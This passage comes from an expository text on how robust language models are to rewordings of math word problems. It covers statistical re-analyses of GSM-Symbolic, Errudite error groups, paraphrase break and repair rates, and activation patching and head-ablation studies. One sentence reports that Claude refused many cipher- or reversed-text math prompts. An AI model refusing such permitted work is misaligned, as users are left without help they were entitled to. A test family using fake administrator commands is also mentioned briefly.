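Several edits of the same problem also provide less evidence than the same number of edits to different problems. This mattered in a dispute over *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of these edits change the answer, but a set with many rewordings of each problem would need the same statistics. Most of the 25 models were less accurate on the new versions, which the researchers took as evidence of limits in the models' logical reasoning.

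The significance test for the drops compared each model's 50 average scores on the new versions with its score on the 100 original questions. It treated the original score as exact, but a score from only 100 questions is uncertain. For a model that gets 77 of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is larger than many of the reported drops.

In 2025, Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would not add much to the main focus of their work. The stricter test could still detect large effects. All 25 models did significantly worse on another set of problems from the same study,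 with irrelevant information added.

Ivanova and colleagues didn't have the results for individual questions, so they had to treat all the answers as independent. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again and took into account which question each version came from. Their statistical model was

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + u_k.$$

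Here $v$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and $\beta_1$ measures the effect of the change. The term $u_k$ is how easy question $k$ is for the model across all its versions. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled the questions, keeping all versions of each question together. Fifty versions of a question that a model always solves then count as one easy question, not as fifty separate successes.

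Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and none did significantly better. After a correction for testing 20 models, only phi-2's fall, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant. Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Some of the apparent weakness in reasoning may therefore have been difficulty with arithmetic. Rewording a problem without changing its numbers avoids this.

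The re-analysis doesn't show that the other models were unaffected. In Długosz and colleagues' results, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. These results aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions and many belong to the same families, but they fit a small general decline better than no decline. The 100 original questions are too few to measure a decline of that size in any single model.

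## Testing the same explanation on many problems

Good rewordings of the orchard problem could show why one solver got it wrong, but not whether sentences of that kind usually mislead the solver. To find out, an analyst can turn the explanation into a rule that selects every problem with the suspect feature, whether or not the solver got it right, and rewrites them all in the same way.

### Turning a hunch into a rule

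Suppose we suspect that the solver adds whenever a sentence describes adding things, even when the problem requires subtraction. A rule for Math23k could select problems in which one sentence adds a number to a quantity to make it equal to a second quantity, and the gold expression subtracts that number. The rule would then rewrite "another N of X makes the number the same as Y" as "there are N fewer X than Y".

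These conditions depend on the text and the gold expression, not on the solver's equation, so the group includes problems the solver got right. The analyst can then compare the solver's accuracy on this group with its accuracy on other subtraction problems, and count how many wrong answers become right after the rewriting and how many right answers become wrong.

The rule also needs limits. "Fewer" works for trees but not for litres of water, and a program that ignores this will produce odd sentences. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) turned 250 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 2,000 versions of each with new numbers. They wrote constraints for every template by hand, such as requiring a price to stay positive. Their edits change the answer, but rules for rewording need the same kind of check.

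They also found a way to sort large numbers of errors. A language model replaces the numbers in a wrong solution with letters, and a program compares the resulting formula with the correct one. If the two match, the solver chose the right operations and only miscalculated. Across six solvers, such miscalculations made up an average of 25% of the errors on the original GSM8K problems. An analyst testing whether misreading caused the errors should set these aside.

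### Errudite and the distracting name

The best example of the whole procedure comes from reading comprehension. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) built a tool for selecting and rewriting groups of questions by rule. They tried it on BiDAF, a neural network that answers questions about a paragraph by picking out a few words from it. The questions came from SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

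One question asks who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*. The paragraph mentions Ron Grainer's original theme, John Debney's 1996 arrangement and Murray Gold's 2005 arrangement. BiDAF gave the wrong person. A natural explanation is that it correctly looked for a person's name, but another name in the paragraph caused it to pick the wrong one. Four of the ten specialists who later tried the tool came up with this explanation, or a version of it, on their own.

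Wu and colleagues expressed it as a series of conditions and measured how often BiDAF gave exactly the right words after adding each one.

| Questions | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| The correct answer is a name, date, number or similar item | 80% |
| The paragraph also contains other items of the same type | 79% |
| BiDAF's answer is of that type too | 88% |

Adding a final condition, that BiDAF's answer has no words in common with the correct one, left 192 errors, or 5.7% of the total. All 192 fit the explanation, but looking only at errors would not have shown that distractors were common and that BiDAF usually answered correctly despite them. It was right 79% of the time when distractors were present, compared with 80% for all questions with this type of answer.

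The 79% group is part of the 80% group, so the one-point gap understates any difference between questions with and without distractors. For example, if nine in ten questions in the 80% group had a distractor, the rest would have scored about 89%. The rise to 88% is partly automatic, because a correct answer always has the right type, so the extra condition can remove only wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the distractors had caused the 192 errors. They used a rule to replace the words BiDAF had wrongly chosen with the symbol "#" and changed nothing else in the paragraph. BiDAF now answered 91 of the questions correctly, which the paper rounds to 48%. In 45 cases (23%) it chose the same place again, even though it now held only "#", so something other than the name must have caused the error. In the other 56 (29%) it gave a different wrong answer, almost always another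 item of the same type. In the *Doctor Who* paragraph, for example, removing Debney still leaves Grainer.

The group accuracies show how much distractors lower accuracy in general, but not what caused any particular error. The rewriting shows that removing a distractor often corrects an error, but only problems the solver got wrong were rewritten, so it can't show how often distractors do harm. A researcher with only the rewriting results might have tried to fix a weakness that affects few problems, and one with only the accuracies might have concluded that distractors never matter.

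However, the rewriting lacks a control. Deleting the wrong answer pushes BiDAF towards its next choice, which will sometimes be right whatever caused the error. Wu and colleagues could have made the same deletion in errors where BiDAF chose the wrong type of item. If about half of those had also become correct, the shared type would have had little to do with the repairs.

A cause that seems obvious can explain fewer errors than expected. BiDAF's software treated a pair of dates such as "1641-1679" as a single word, so the network couldn't pick out just the second year. A rule that put spaces around the dash changed 13 of the paragraphs with this sort of error. Only 4 of the answers became correct, while 5 stayed the same and 4 changed to a different wrong answer.

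Another rule is closer to the rewordings in this method. One of the specialists noticed that BiDAF gave overlong answers to "why" questions and changed the opening to "What is the reason that". Of the 151 reworded questions, 46 got shorter answers and 6 got longer ones. The answers to 19 questions overlapped more with the correct answer, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many got worse.

### One description, many groups

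A description in ordinary language is too vague to serve as a rule. Wu and colleagues asked the ten specialists, who had each built one to six reading-comprehension models, to reproduce error groups from an earlier analysis in which researchers sorted 50 BiDAF errors by hand. One group, "imprecise answer boundaries", was for answers with a few words too many or too few.

The specialists rated their confidence that they had captured this group at an average of 4.8 out of 5, but their versions covered anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of all BiDAF's errors. Two of them interpreted the same phrase in different but reasonable ways. One allowed answers to be off by up to two words at either end, which selected 22.1% of the errors. The other required a high overlap score with the correct answer, which selected 13.8%.

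"Sentences that describe an event the reader has to undo" would probably produce a similar spread. An analyst should therefore write the rule before seeing which version gives the most repairs, and publish the rule itself. Small samples add to the uncertainty. The ten published error analyses that Wu and colleagues surveyed each covered between 50 and 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total.

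### Sentence complexity as an explanation

In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) proposed that language models often fail word problems because the sentences are grammatically complicated or unfamiliar, even when the mathematics is easy. They applied this explanation to four collections of problems and tested five open models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

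Their measure of complexity builds on a theory of human reading, according to which a sentence is harder when related words are far apart. Each word can have three costs. The discourse cost $D$ is 1 for every noun, name, number or verb. The integration cost $I$ counts how many such words stand between a word and the one it depends on grammatically. The storage cost $S$ counts the grammatical expectations still open at that point, such as a subject waiting for its verb. For a problem $q$ of $|q|$ words, the score is

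$$\mathrm{DLT}_{\text{norm}}(q) = \frac{\sum I}{\sum D} + \frac{\max S}{|q|} + \sum D.$$

In the example sentence "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", five words have a discourse cost. The number 12 comes between "brushes" and "horses", which adds an integration cost of 1.

On GSM8K, the problems the models got wrong had higher average scores than those they got right. The gap ranged from 2.8 to 5.2 points, on averages of about 22 to 29, and was statistically significant for all five models. It was significant for four models on SVAMP, three on ASDiv and one on MultiArith, whose problems have simpler and more uniform wording.

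Williamson and colleagues describe the score as independent of length, but its last term counts content words. If a problem contained the Melissa sentence twice, that term would rise from 5 to 10, although neither sentence would be more complicated. Longer GSM8K problems also tend to need more steps, so the gap could come from harder mathematics. A fairer test would compare problems that need the same number of operations.

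The rewording experiment is a more direct test. For each failed problem, a program found a solved problem with a similar grammatical structure. Llama 3 8B then rewrote the failed problem to match that structure while keeping its meaning, and the original model produced a new answer. The table gives the share of failed problems that the model solved after rewording, calculated from the paper's counts.

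| Model | GSM8K accuracy before | Repaired: GSM8K | Repaired: SVAMP | Repaired: MultiArith | Repaired: ASDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 7B | 24.0% | 15% | 21% | 31% | 27% |
| Gemma 7B | 37.8% | 13% | 19% | 21% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% | 22% | 23% | 50% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 32% | 20% | 68% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5% | 28% | 19% | 17% | 22% |

The highest repair rate, 68%, is based on only 22 errors, of which the rewording fixed 15. In most of the other cases, the rewording fixed between a fifth and a third of the errors. Williamson and colleagues conclude that many errors come from a mismatch between a problem's wording and the structures a model has learned.

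The repairs don't establish this, because the study has no control rewordings and didn't reword any problems the model had already solved. Some of the successful edits hardly simplified anything. In one problem, Andrew's four friends "decided to bring food", and the model had to work out how many slices they have "if each of them brought 4 slices of pizza". In the new version, they "decide to bring food" and "each bring 4 slices". The nouns, verbs and numbers are the same apart from the tense, so the main term of the complexity score doesn't change, but Qwen's answer went from wrong to right.

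The check that the rewordings kept the original meaning was also limited. One annotator read ten pairs and approved them all. Even if the pairs were a random sample, that result is compatible with faults in up to about a quarter of the rewordings. One of the ten approved pairs is doubtful. The original problem asks how many boxes Jam and her sister need, and it says Jam has "three boxes full of pencils", which shows that a box holds 8 pencils. The rewording says only "three boxes of pencils", so a box might hold more.

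### What ordinary paraphrases do

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides something like the missing control. It paraphrased both problems that models had solved and problems they had failed, without trying to simplify them. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each of 989 GSM8K problems, and an average of about eight per problem passed the automatic checks of meaning. The models answered at temperature zero. A problem counted as broken if the original answer was right but the majority answer across the wordings was wrong, and as repaired in the opposite case.

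| Model | Right on the original | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.7% | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.8% | 10.9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.0% | 4.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 1.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.0% | 2.3% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking mode | 95.4% | 2.5% | 15.9% |

Both studies tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Ordinary paraphrases repaired 23% of Llama's GSM8K errors and 22% of Qwen's, while rewordings meant to simplify repaired 32% and 28%. The comparison is rough because one study used a majority of several wordings and the other used a single rewording, but it suggests that almost any new wording would have produced most of Williamson and colleagues' repairs. Simpler grammar might account for the rest.

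The problems a model gets wrong only after rewording matter as much as the ones that rewording fixes. In the study of sentence complexity, Llama 3 8B had solved about 995 GSM8K problems. If rewording had made it fail 10.9% of those, it would have lost about 108 right answers and gained 103. Qwen2.5 7B would have lost about 51 and gained 57. The accuracy gains of 7.8 and 4.3 percentage points that Williamson and colleagues report might therefore disappear if the models had to answer reworded versions of every problem.

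The percentages in the table can mislead because the two columns are shares of very different totals. GPT-4.1 got about 58 problems wrong in their original wording and 912 right, so its 22.4% repair rate represents 13 repairs, fewer than the 17 breaks in its 1.9% break rate. Someone who reworded only the failures would have attributed a fifth of them to wording and missed the breaks. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which changes names and number formats, leaves out repairs instead, because it counts only breaks as flips.

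### Faulty rewordings in large collections

Thousands of rewordings are too many to read closely, and some of the apparent breaks come from paraphrases that changed the problem. Human judges agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they reviewed. In earlier work by Kumar and colleagues, raters found that about one in seven automatic paraphrases no longer led to the original equation. The newer result is an improvement, but the checks can still be wrong.

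Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of problems on which a model's majority answer disagreed with its original result, in either direction, fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Faulty paraphrases therefore probably explain a large part of the stronger models' instability but very little of the weaker model's.

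Faulty paraphrases have an even larger effect on stricter measures. GPT-4.1 got every wording right for only 70% of the problems, but one faulty paraphrase is enough to make a whole set count as a failure. If 3% of paraphrases were faulty, more than a fifth of sets of eight would contain at least one.

Comparing models can find some of these faults. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, flag a rewording when most models get the original right and the new version wrong. They applied this to MathCheck, an existing collection of reworded math problems, and found incorrect paraphrases in 4 of 129 groups. Removing those moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth among the models tested. In a set of theorem statements they generated themselves, 7 of the 15 paraphrases they audited in one category were wrong. A rewording that every model gets wrong could also be correct but difficult, so a person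 still has to read the flagged rewordings.

Some real sensitivity to wording remained after these checks. When asked whether statements were true, every model was right about the same 43 theorems in their standard wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 got at least one equivalent version wrong for 41.9% of these theorems, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 4.7%. The models also struggled with different kinds of rewording. Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the versions that swapped the two sides of a comparison, such as "0 is at most √x" for "√x is at least 0", while GPT-4o failed none. GPT-4o did worse when the rewording spelled out a definition. A rule that fixes one model's errors may therefore not help another model.

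### How often reasoning models still fail

Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where the models write a long chain of thought before answering. The larger models solved about 95% of the original GSM8K problems and 91% of all the wordings. Paraphrasing turned 2.2% to 2.5% of their right answers into wrong ones. Thinking helped small models most, cutting this rate from 16.0% to 7.6% for Qwen3 0.6B.

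In an August 2026 study, Golsefid found similarly small effects for paraphrases but much larger ones for other edits. She expanded 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 tests in seven families. The six families that keep the correct answer use paraphrases, typing errors, unusual formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra text, or conflicting instructions. The scores below, except those for the original problems, give more weight to tests in which more of the text changed.

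| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4 mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 56.1% |

No model reached its collapse point under paraphrasing, even when the new text had little in common with the original. All four reached it under conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion of the wrong operation to a fake administrator command. Adding these instructions leaves the problem's own sentences unchanged, so rewording one of those sentences wouldn't explain the error.

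The seventh family made problems unanswerable. When essential information was missing, the models flagged this 92% to 95% of the time. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, three of the four flagged it only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer as usual. An analyst therefore can't rely on a model to flag a rewording that accidentally makes a problem impossible.

Newer models have been tested mainly on competition mathematics. *Magenta* (September 2026) reports results on paraphrases of the problems from AIME 2026, an American high-school competition. The accuracy of K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and that of the smaller K2-Horizon-7B fell from 80% to 70%. The competition has 30 problems, so these are net losses of one and three problems. When the models worked with a system that checks their reasoning in the proof language Lean, both solved every problem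 in both wordings.

Some models still have trouble when the text changes far more than it would from rewording a sentence. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical transformations, including ciphers and reversed text, to problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. The leading commercial models mostly coped, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts, while the average accuracy of open models fell by up to 54%. In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026), the answers of five models that had to respond directly often changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when a story problem was rewritten as an equation in words or symbols.

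The better models in these studies lose roughly one right answer in fifty when school problems are paraphrased in ordinary ways, and some of those losses are due to flaws in the paraphrase. These studies did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may well fail less often.

### When errors are rare

A method that starts from wrong answers has few cases to study when a model makes few errors. Suppose a model fails 2% of problems, and 5% of all problems have the suspect feature. About 66 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems would have the feature, and unless it makes errors more likely, the model would fail only one or two of those. Collecting 20 such failures would take about 20,000 problems.

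A repair rate means little when a model makes only a few errors. On problems from MATH-500, a harder collection, Faghih and colleagues report that paraphrasing repaired 100% of the errors of Qwen3 14B in thinking mode, but the model had made only one. Qwen3 1.7B in thinking mode had a repair rate of 0%, based on two errors, and Qwen3 8B had no rate because it got every original problem right.

Repeating the same problems doesn't solve this. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. Using a chain of thought, the model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in 5 it solved only the altered version. But the pairs came from 100 original problems, each used about ten times, so the 21 failures on original wordings could come from only two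 or three different problems. One problem produced the same wrong answer every time, whichever of three solution methods the model used. Kutakh attributes this to a basic misunderstanding by the model, but a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

An analyst can get more errors by using a smaller model or turning off thinking mode, though the causes may differ from those in the model of interest. Harder problems also produce more errors, but a failure on a competition problem is less likely to come from misreading a sentence. The analyst can instead generate new school problems with the feature suspected of causing the error, which keeps the model and the type of task the same. The numbers and the story can vary across these problems so that one odd problem doesn't dominate the results.

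An analyst can also start with a problem that the model solves and a paraphrase that it fails, treating the paraphrase as the error to explain and the original as a rewording that repairs it. Both versions need fresh runs first, because the paraphrase was picked for failing, and a person should confirm that they still have the same answer. Changing one feature at a time between the two versions may then show which difference matters.

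## Comparing the located sentence with measurements inside the model

Rewording a sentence shows which words change the solver's calculation, but not what happens between reading those words and writing the equation. A solver that adds 35 in the orchard problem may have represented the relation between the two kinds of tree incorrectly, or represented it correctly and then selected the wrong operation. The same rewording could fix either mistake.

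Telling them apart requires measurements inside the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, with one vector for each token at every layer. Each layer updates these vectors using attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Locating an error in the computation means finding the layers, tokens or heads that carry it.

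### Copying internal values between two wordings

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which values change the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its vectors. The researcher then runs "The Colosseum is in", which normally gives "Rome", but replaces the vector at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the model now prefers "Paris", that vector carried the difference between the two landmarks. Repeating this at every layer and token shows where that difference affects the output.

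The original problem and a rewording that repairs the error make a suitable pair of texts. The solver of Jie and colleagues is a simple example because it chooses its steps from only five vectors, those for 255, 35, 20 and two constants. An analyst could save the three number vectors from the reworded orchard problem and copy them, one at a time, into a run of the original. If the new vector for 35 is enough to make subtraction score highest, the effect of the second sentence reached the solver through that number's vector. If only the vector for 255 does this, the sentence must have changed how the language model represented the apple trees. Copying all three would certainly repair the first step, because the solver would then have the same input as in the reworded problem.

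Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying also matters. Copying values from a successful run into a failed one shows which values are sufficient for a repair, while copying in the other direction shows which values the model needs to stay right. Suppose the orchard solver subtracts only when the vectors for 255 and 35 are both good. Copying just one good vector into the failed run then changes nothing, but damaging either one in the successful run breaks it. If one good vector is enough, copying either one repairs the failed run, but damaging just one in the successful run changes nothing. An analyst who tries only one direction can miss a part that matters.

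Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two texts. The orchard rewording changed several things, so patching would trace all of them at once. Using a pair that differs in only one respect makes both the measurements inside the model and the answers easier to interpret, for the same reason.

Patching is difficult to apply to a reworded sentence because it copies values token by token, and the new sentence rarely has the same number of tokens as the original. Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, compared Arabic word problems before and after replacing foreign names, places, currencies and numerals with local ones. When the old and new expressions differed in length, they patched only as many tokens as the shorter one had, which may leave part of a long name unchanged. The problem is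 worse for whole sentences, which is one reason most patching studies use small edits.

### The same edits in three models

Han, Rizk and Santosh used patching in *Fragile Reasoning* to compare how small edits cause different models to fail. They made 677 pairs of original and edited GSM8K problems, changing names in 341 pairs and number formats in 336, such as from "$5" to "5 dollars". They ran three models once on each version at temperature zero. The first three numeric columns give the share of all pairs in which the model solved the original and failed the edited version.

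| Model | Broken: names | Broken: number formats | Broken: all pairs | Repaired by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 |

For the last column, Han and colleagues took the first 60 failures of each model. At the tokens where the two texts differed, they replaced the vectors with those from the successful run, one layer at a time. They conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow part of the model, where replacing the vectors can stop them, while Mistral's and Qwen's spread along many routes.

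If this is right, similar edits can cause failures that are localized in one model and spread out in another. An analyst who found that "5 dollars" misled all three models would have one explanation in the text, but the explanation inside each model might be different. Chance can't account for the gap, because with 60 cases, a result of 0 is compatible with a true repair rate of up to about 6%, and a result of 43 with a rate of 59% to 82%.

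But an error that one kind of patch fails to repair may not be spread out. Han and colleagues also switched off one component at a time by setting the output of a layer's attention or MLP to zero. Switching off a single MLP repaired 29 of Qwen's 60 failures, and switching off attention in a single layer repaired 24. In Mistral the figures were 21 and 27. Changes in one place therefore repaired many errors that patching didn't.

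These repairs are weak evidence for a location, because an error counted as repaired if the change worked at any one layer. Qwen has 28 layers, so each of its failures had 28 chances to be repaired with each component. Llama's errors seem especially easy to repair, since switching off attention worked at almost 6 of its 32 layers on average. Some of the 43 repairs by patching may have the same explanation. Patches from unrelated problems would have shown how many, but Han and colleagues report no such control.

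They call Mistral's failures "distributed" and Qwen's "entangled", depending on whether switching off attention or MLPs repaired more of them. In each model the difference is only five or six cases out of 60, which could well be chance.

Qwen's result is also odd in itself. Restoring the original vectors at the first layer is almost the same as restoring the original words, so it should usually bring back the right answer, just as copying all three number vectors would in the orchard problem. It could fail if the tokens didn't line up. A model may split "$5" and "5 dollars" into different numbers of tokens, and one extra token shifts every token after it. In describing their method, Han and colleagues don't explain how they matched tokens in such cases, so part of the contrast between the models might come from how each splits text.

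The share of problems that broke is also surprisingly high. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, ordinary paraphrases broke only 4.6% of Qwen2.5 7B's right answers. The study's use of majority answers seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference, but the way a program extracts the answer might. A model that has just read "5 dollars" could write its answer as "18 dollars", and a strict program might mark that wrong. The patch would then repair the format of the answer, not the calculation.

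The study is also limited to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a single run at temperature zero can't distinguish a stable error from a near tie. The first 60 failures, which were the ones patched, may not be typical. Each model failed on at least 62 of the name changes, so if those came first in the list, none of the patched failures involved a number format.

Han and colleagues also tested whether knowing the location helps fix a model in general. They calculated the average difference between the vectors for original and edited problems and added it to the model's vectors on the edited ones. This repaired 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. The ranking of the models fits their classification, but even Llama's rate is far below the 72% achieved by patching. A patch uses values from a successful run on the same problem, so it works only when the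 analyst already has a wording that the model gets right.

### Tracing one distracting clause

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied a much larger model, the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, using more closely matched pairs and more controls. They divide its work on a word problem into four stages. In one of their examples, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns.

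| Stage | Layers | What the model has worked out by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | up to 22 | an amount comes in, two amounts are used, and the rest is sold at a price |
| Operation planning | 23–36 | $(x - y - z) \times u$ |
| Operand binding | 37–40 | $(16 - 3 - 4) \times 2$ |
| Computation | 41–80 | 18 |

Evidence from probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a piece of information in a vector, supports three of the boundaries. Qu and Gomes applied probes to the vector just before the model writes its answer. At layer 22, the probes' accuracy in detecting names and objects from the story fell from 78% to 53%, which is close to guessing. The probes detected the problem's numbers with 77% accuracy from layer 40, and the final answer with 93% accuracy at layer 80.

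The end of operation planning, at layer 36, depends on patching. Qu and Gomes paired problems that differed in one required operation and copied the vectors for the whole question from one to the other. They measured the effect as

$$\rho = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability of a given answer. The source is the run that supplies the values and the target is the run that receives them. A value of 1 means that the patch makes this probability the same as in the source run, and 0 means that it has no effect.

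For these pairs, $\rho$ was 1.00 before layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 36. By then, the model had moved most of the relevant information from the question to later tokens, where patching the question couldn't change it. For pairs that differed only in their numbers, $\rho$ was still 0.62 at layer 39 and fell to 0.26 at layer 40. The contrast between the two kinds of pair is the best reason to interpret layers 23 to 36 as planning, because either result alone would show only when the model stopped depending on the question's tokens.

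Qu and Gomes then tested distraction, using problems they made themselves because Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released the *GSM-Symbolic* problems with irrelevant information. Each problem contains one extra clause with a number that looks relevant but isn't. A control version has a neutral clause with the same number, and filler words make the two texts equally long. The correct answer never changes. With a chain of thought, the model solved 95.0% of the problems without an extra clause, 89.8% with the neutral clause and 78.0% with the distracting one. When the neutral clause contained no number, accuracy was 94.1%. An unneeded number therefore lowers accuracy somewhat even in a neutral clause, and wording that makes the number look relevant lowers it more.

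Replacing the distracting clause with the neutral one preserves the answer and is much better controlled than the orchard edit. Qu and Gomes selected 346 pairs in which this rewording repaired the error, and copied the question's vectors from the successful run into the failed one. The effect of copying was complete up to layer 22 but had dropped to 0.10 by layer 36. The drop occurs in the same layers as for the pairs with different operations, so they conclude that the clause corrupts the model's plan. They found corresponding drops in Gemma-2-9B, between layers 11 and 27, and in Qwen-2.5-14B, between layers 23 and 31.

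The rewording shows that the clause's wording misled the model. The patching adds evidence, unavailable from the answers alone, that the model went wrong when choosing operations rather than when filling in the numbers or doing the arithmetic. However, the pairs come from only 25 problem templates, and every error involves an irrelevant clause. A sentence that the solver needs but misunderstands, like the one in the orchard problem, might cause an error at a different stage.

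Qu and Gomes looked for the attention heads responsible for the errors. In each wrong solution, they found the point just before the first sentence that used the distracting number. Within layers 23 to 36, they identified 163 heads whose attention to the clause made that sentence more likely and 134 whose attention made it less likely. Together these are more than a quarter of the heads in those layers, so the location is fairly broad.

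Switching off all 297 selected heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 2% on problems the model normally solved. Switching off 297 random heads from other layers left accuracy at 98%. Two annotators read a sample of the failures without knowing which heads were off. They classed 91% of the sampled failures as wrong or missing operations when the selected heads were off, compared with 10% when the random heads were off.

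The model got one problem wrong in both conditions. A fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles wide, so it needs 398 ÷ 3 × 42 = 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With the random heads off, the model chose the right operations but answered 5,570. With the selected heads off, it worked out the time per mile but never multiplied it by 42, and answered 398.

### Why 19% of the errors disappeared anyway

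Qu and Gomes also tried to repair the distracted model by doubling the output of a set of heads. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right.

| Heads with doubled output | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads working against the distraction | 51% | 31% | 26% |
| Heads working towards it | 33% | 37% | 24% |
| Random heads from other layers | 19% | 22% | 21% |

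Not all of the 51% can be attributed to these particular heads, because doubling random heads, which Qu and Gomes had no reason to connect with the distraction, repaired 19% of Llama's errors. The choice of heads accounts for the remaining 32 percentage points, which is still a large effect, about four times its standard error.

The test used only problems the model had got wrong, and some of those errors were probably near ties that almost any disturbance could reverse. Rewording could also reverse such errors. In Faghih and colleagues' study, ordinary paraphrases repaired about a fifth of the wrong answers, so anyone counting repairs has to subtract a baseline, measured with control edits on the same errors.

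In the smaller models, the selected heads did not clearly repair more errors than random heads. In Qwen, the selected heads repaired 26% and 24% of the errors and the random ones 21%, a difference well within the margin of error. The largest gap in Gemma was 15 points, only a little more than one standard error. The patching results carried over to these models much better than the repairs did.

Even in Llama, some results were unexpected. Doubling the heads that work towards the distraction repaired 33% of the errors, when it should have made the problem worse. Qu and Gomes point out that they chose the heads only for their direct response to the distracting clause at one moment, whereas doubling a head changes everything it does throughout the solution. Doubling both sets together repaired 45%, less than the 51% from one set alone, so the effect of one set depends on the state of the other.

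Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally can't detect this kind of dependence. If patching a head raises the score of the right answer by 0.5, a researcher can't tell from that measurement whether the head would still add 0.5 after an earlier head has changed. To find out, the researcher has to change the earlier head and then measure the later one with and without its patch. Kadu and colleagues did this for two connected heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size, so single patches can be a good guide. A sweep that rewords one sentence at a time likewise can't detect whether the effect of rewording one sentence depends on the wording of another.

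A stricter control for Qu and Gomes's experiment would use random heads from layers 23 to 36. Their random heads came from other layers, so they differed from the selected ones in position as well as function. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared the two kinds of control in GPT-2 small on a task that required the model to repeat a word. Random heads from the same layers as the selected ones had nearly twice the average effect of random heads from the whole model. The selected heads still had a far larger effect than either, but Huang's comparison suggests that the 19% baseline could be too low.

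Huang also found that an easy programming mistake can invalidate such a test. Code meant to switch off one head instead removed a mixture of several heads' outputs, because it acted after the model had combined them. None of the five heads that ranked as most important with the faulty code were in the top five with the corrected code.

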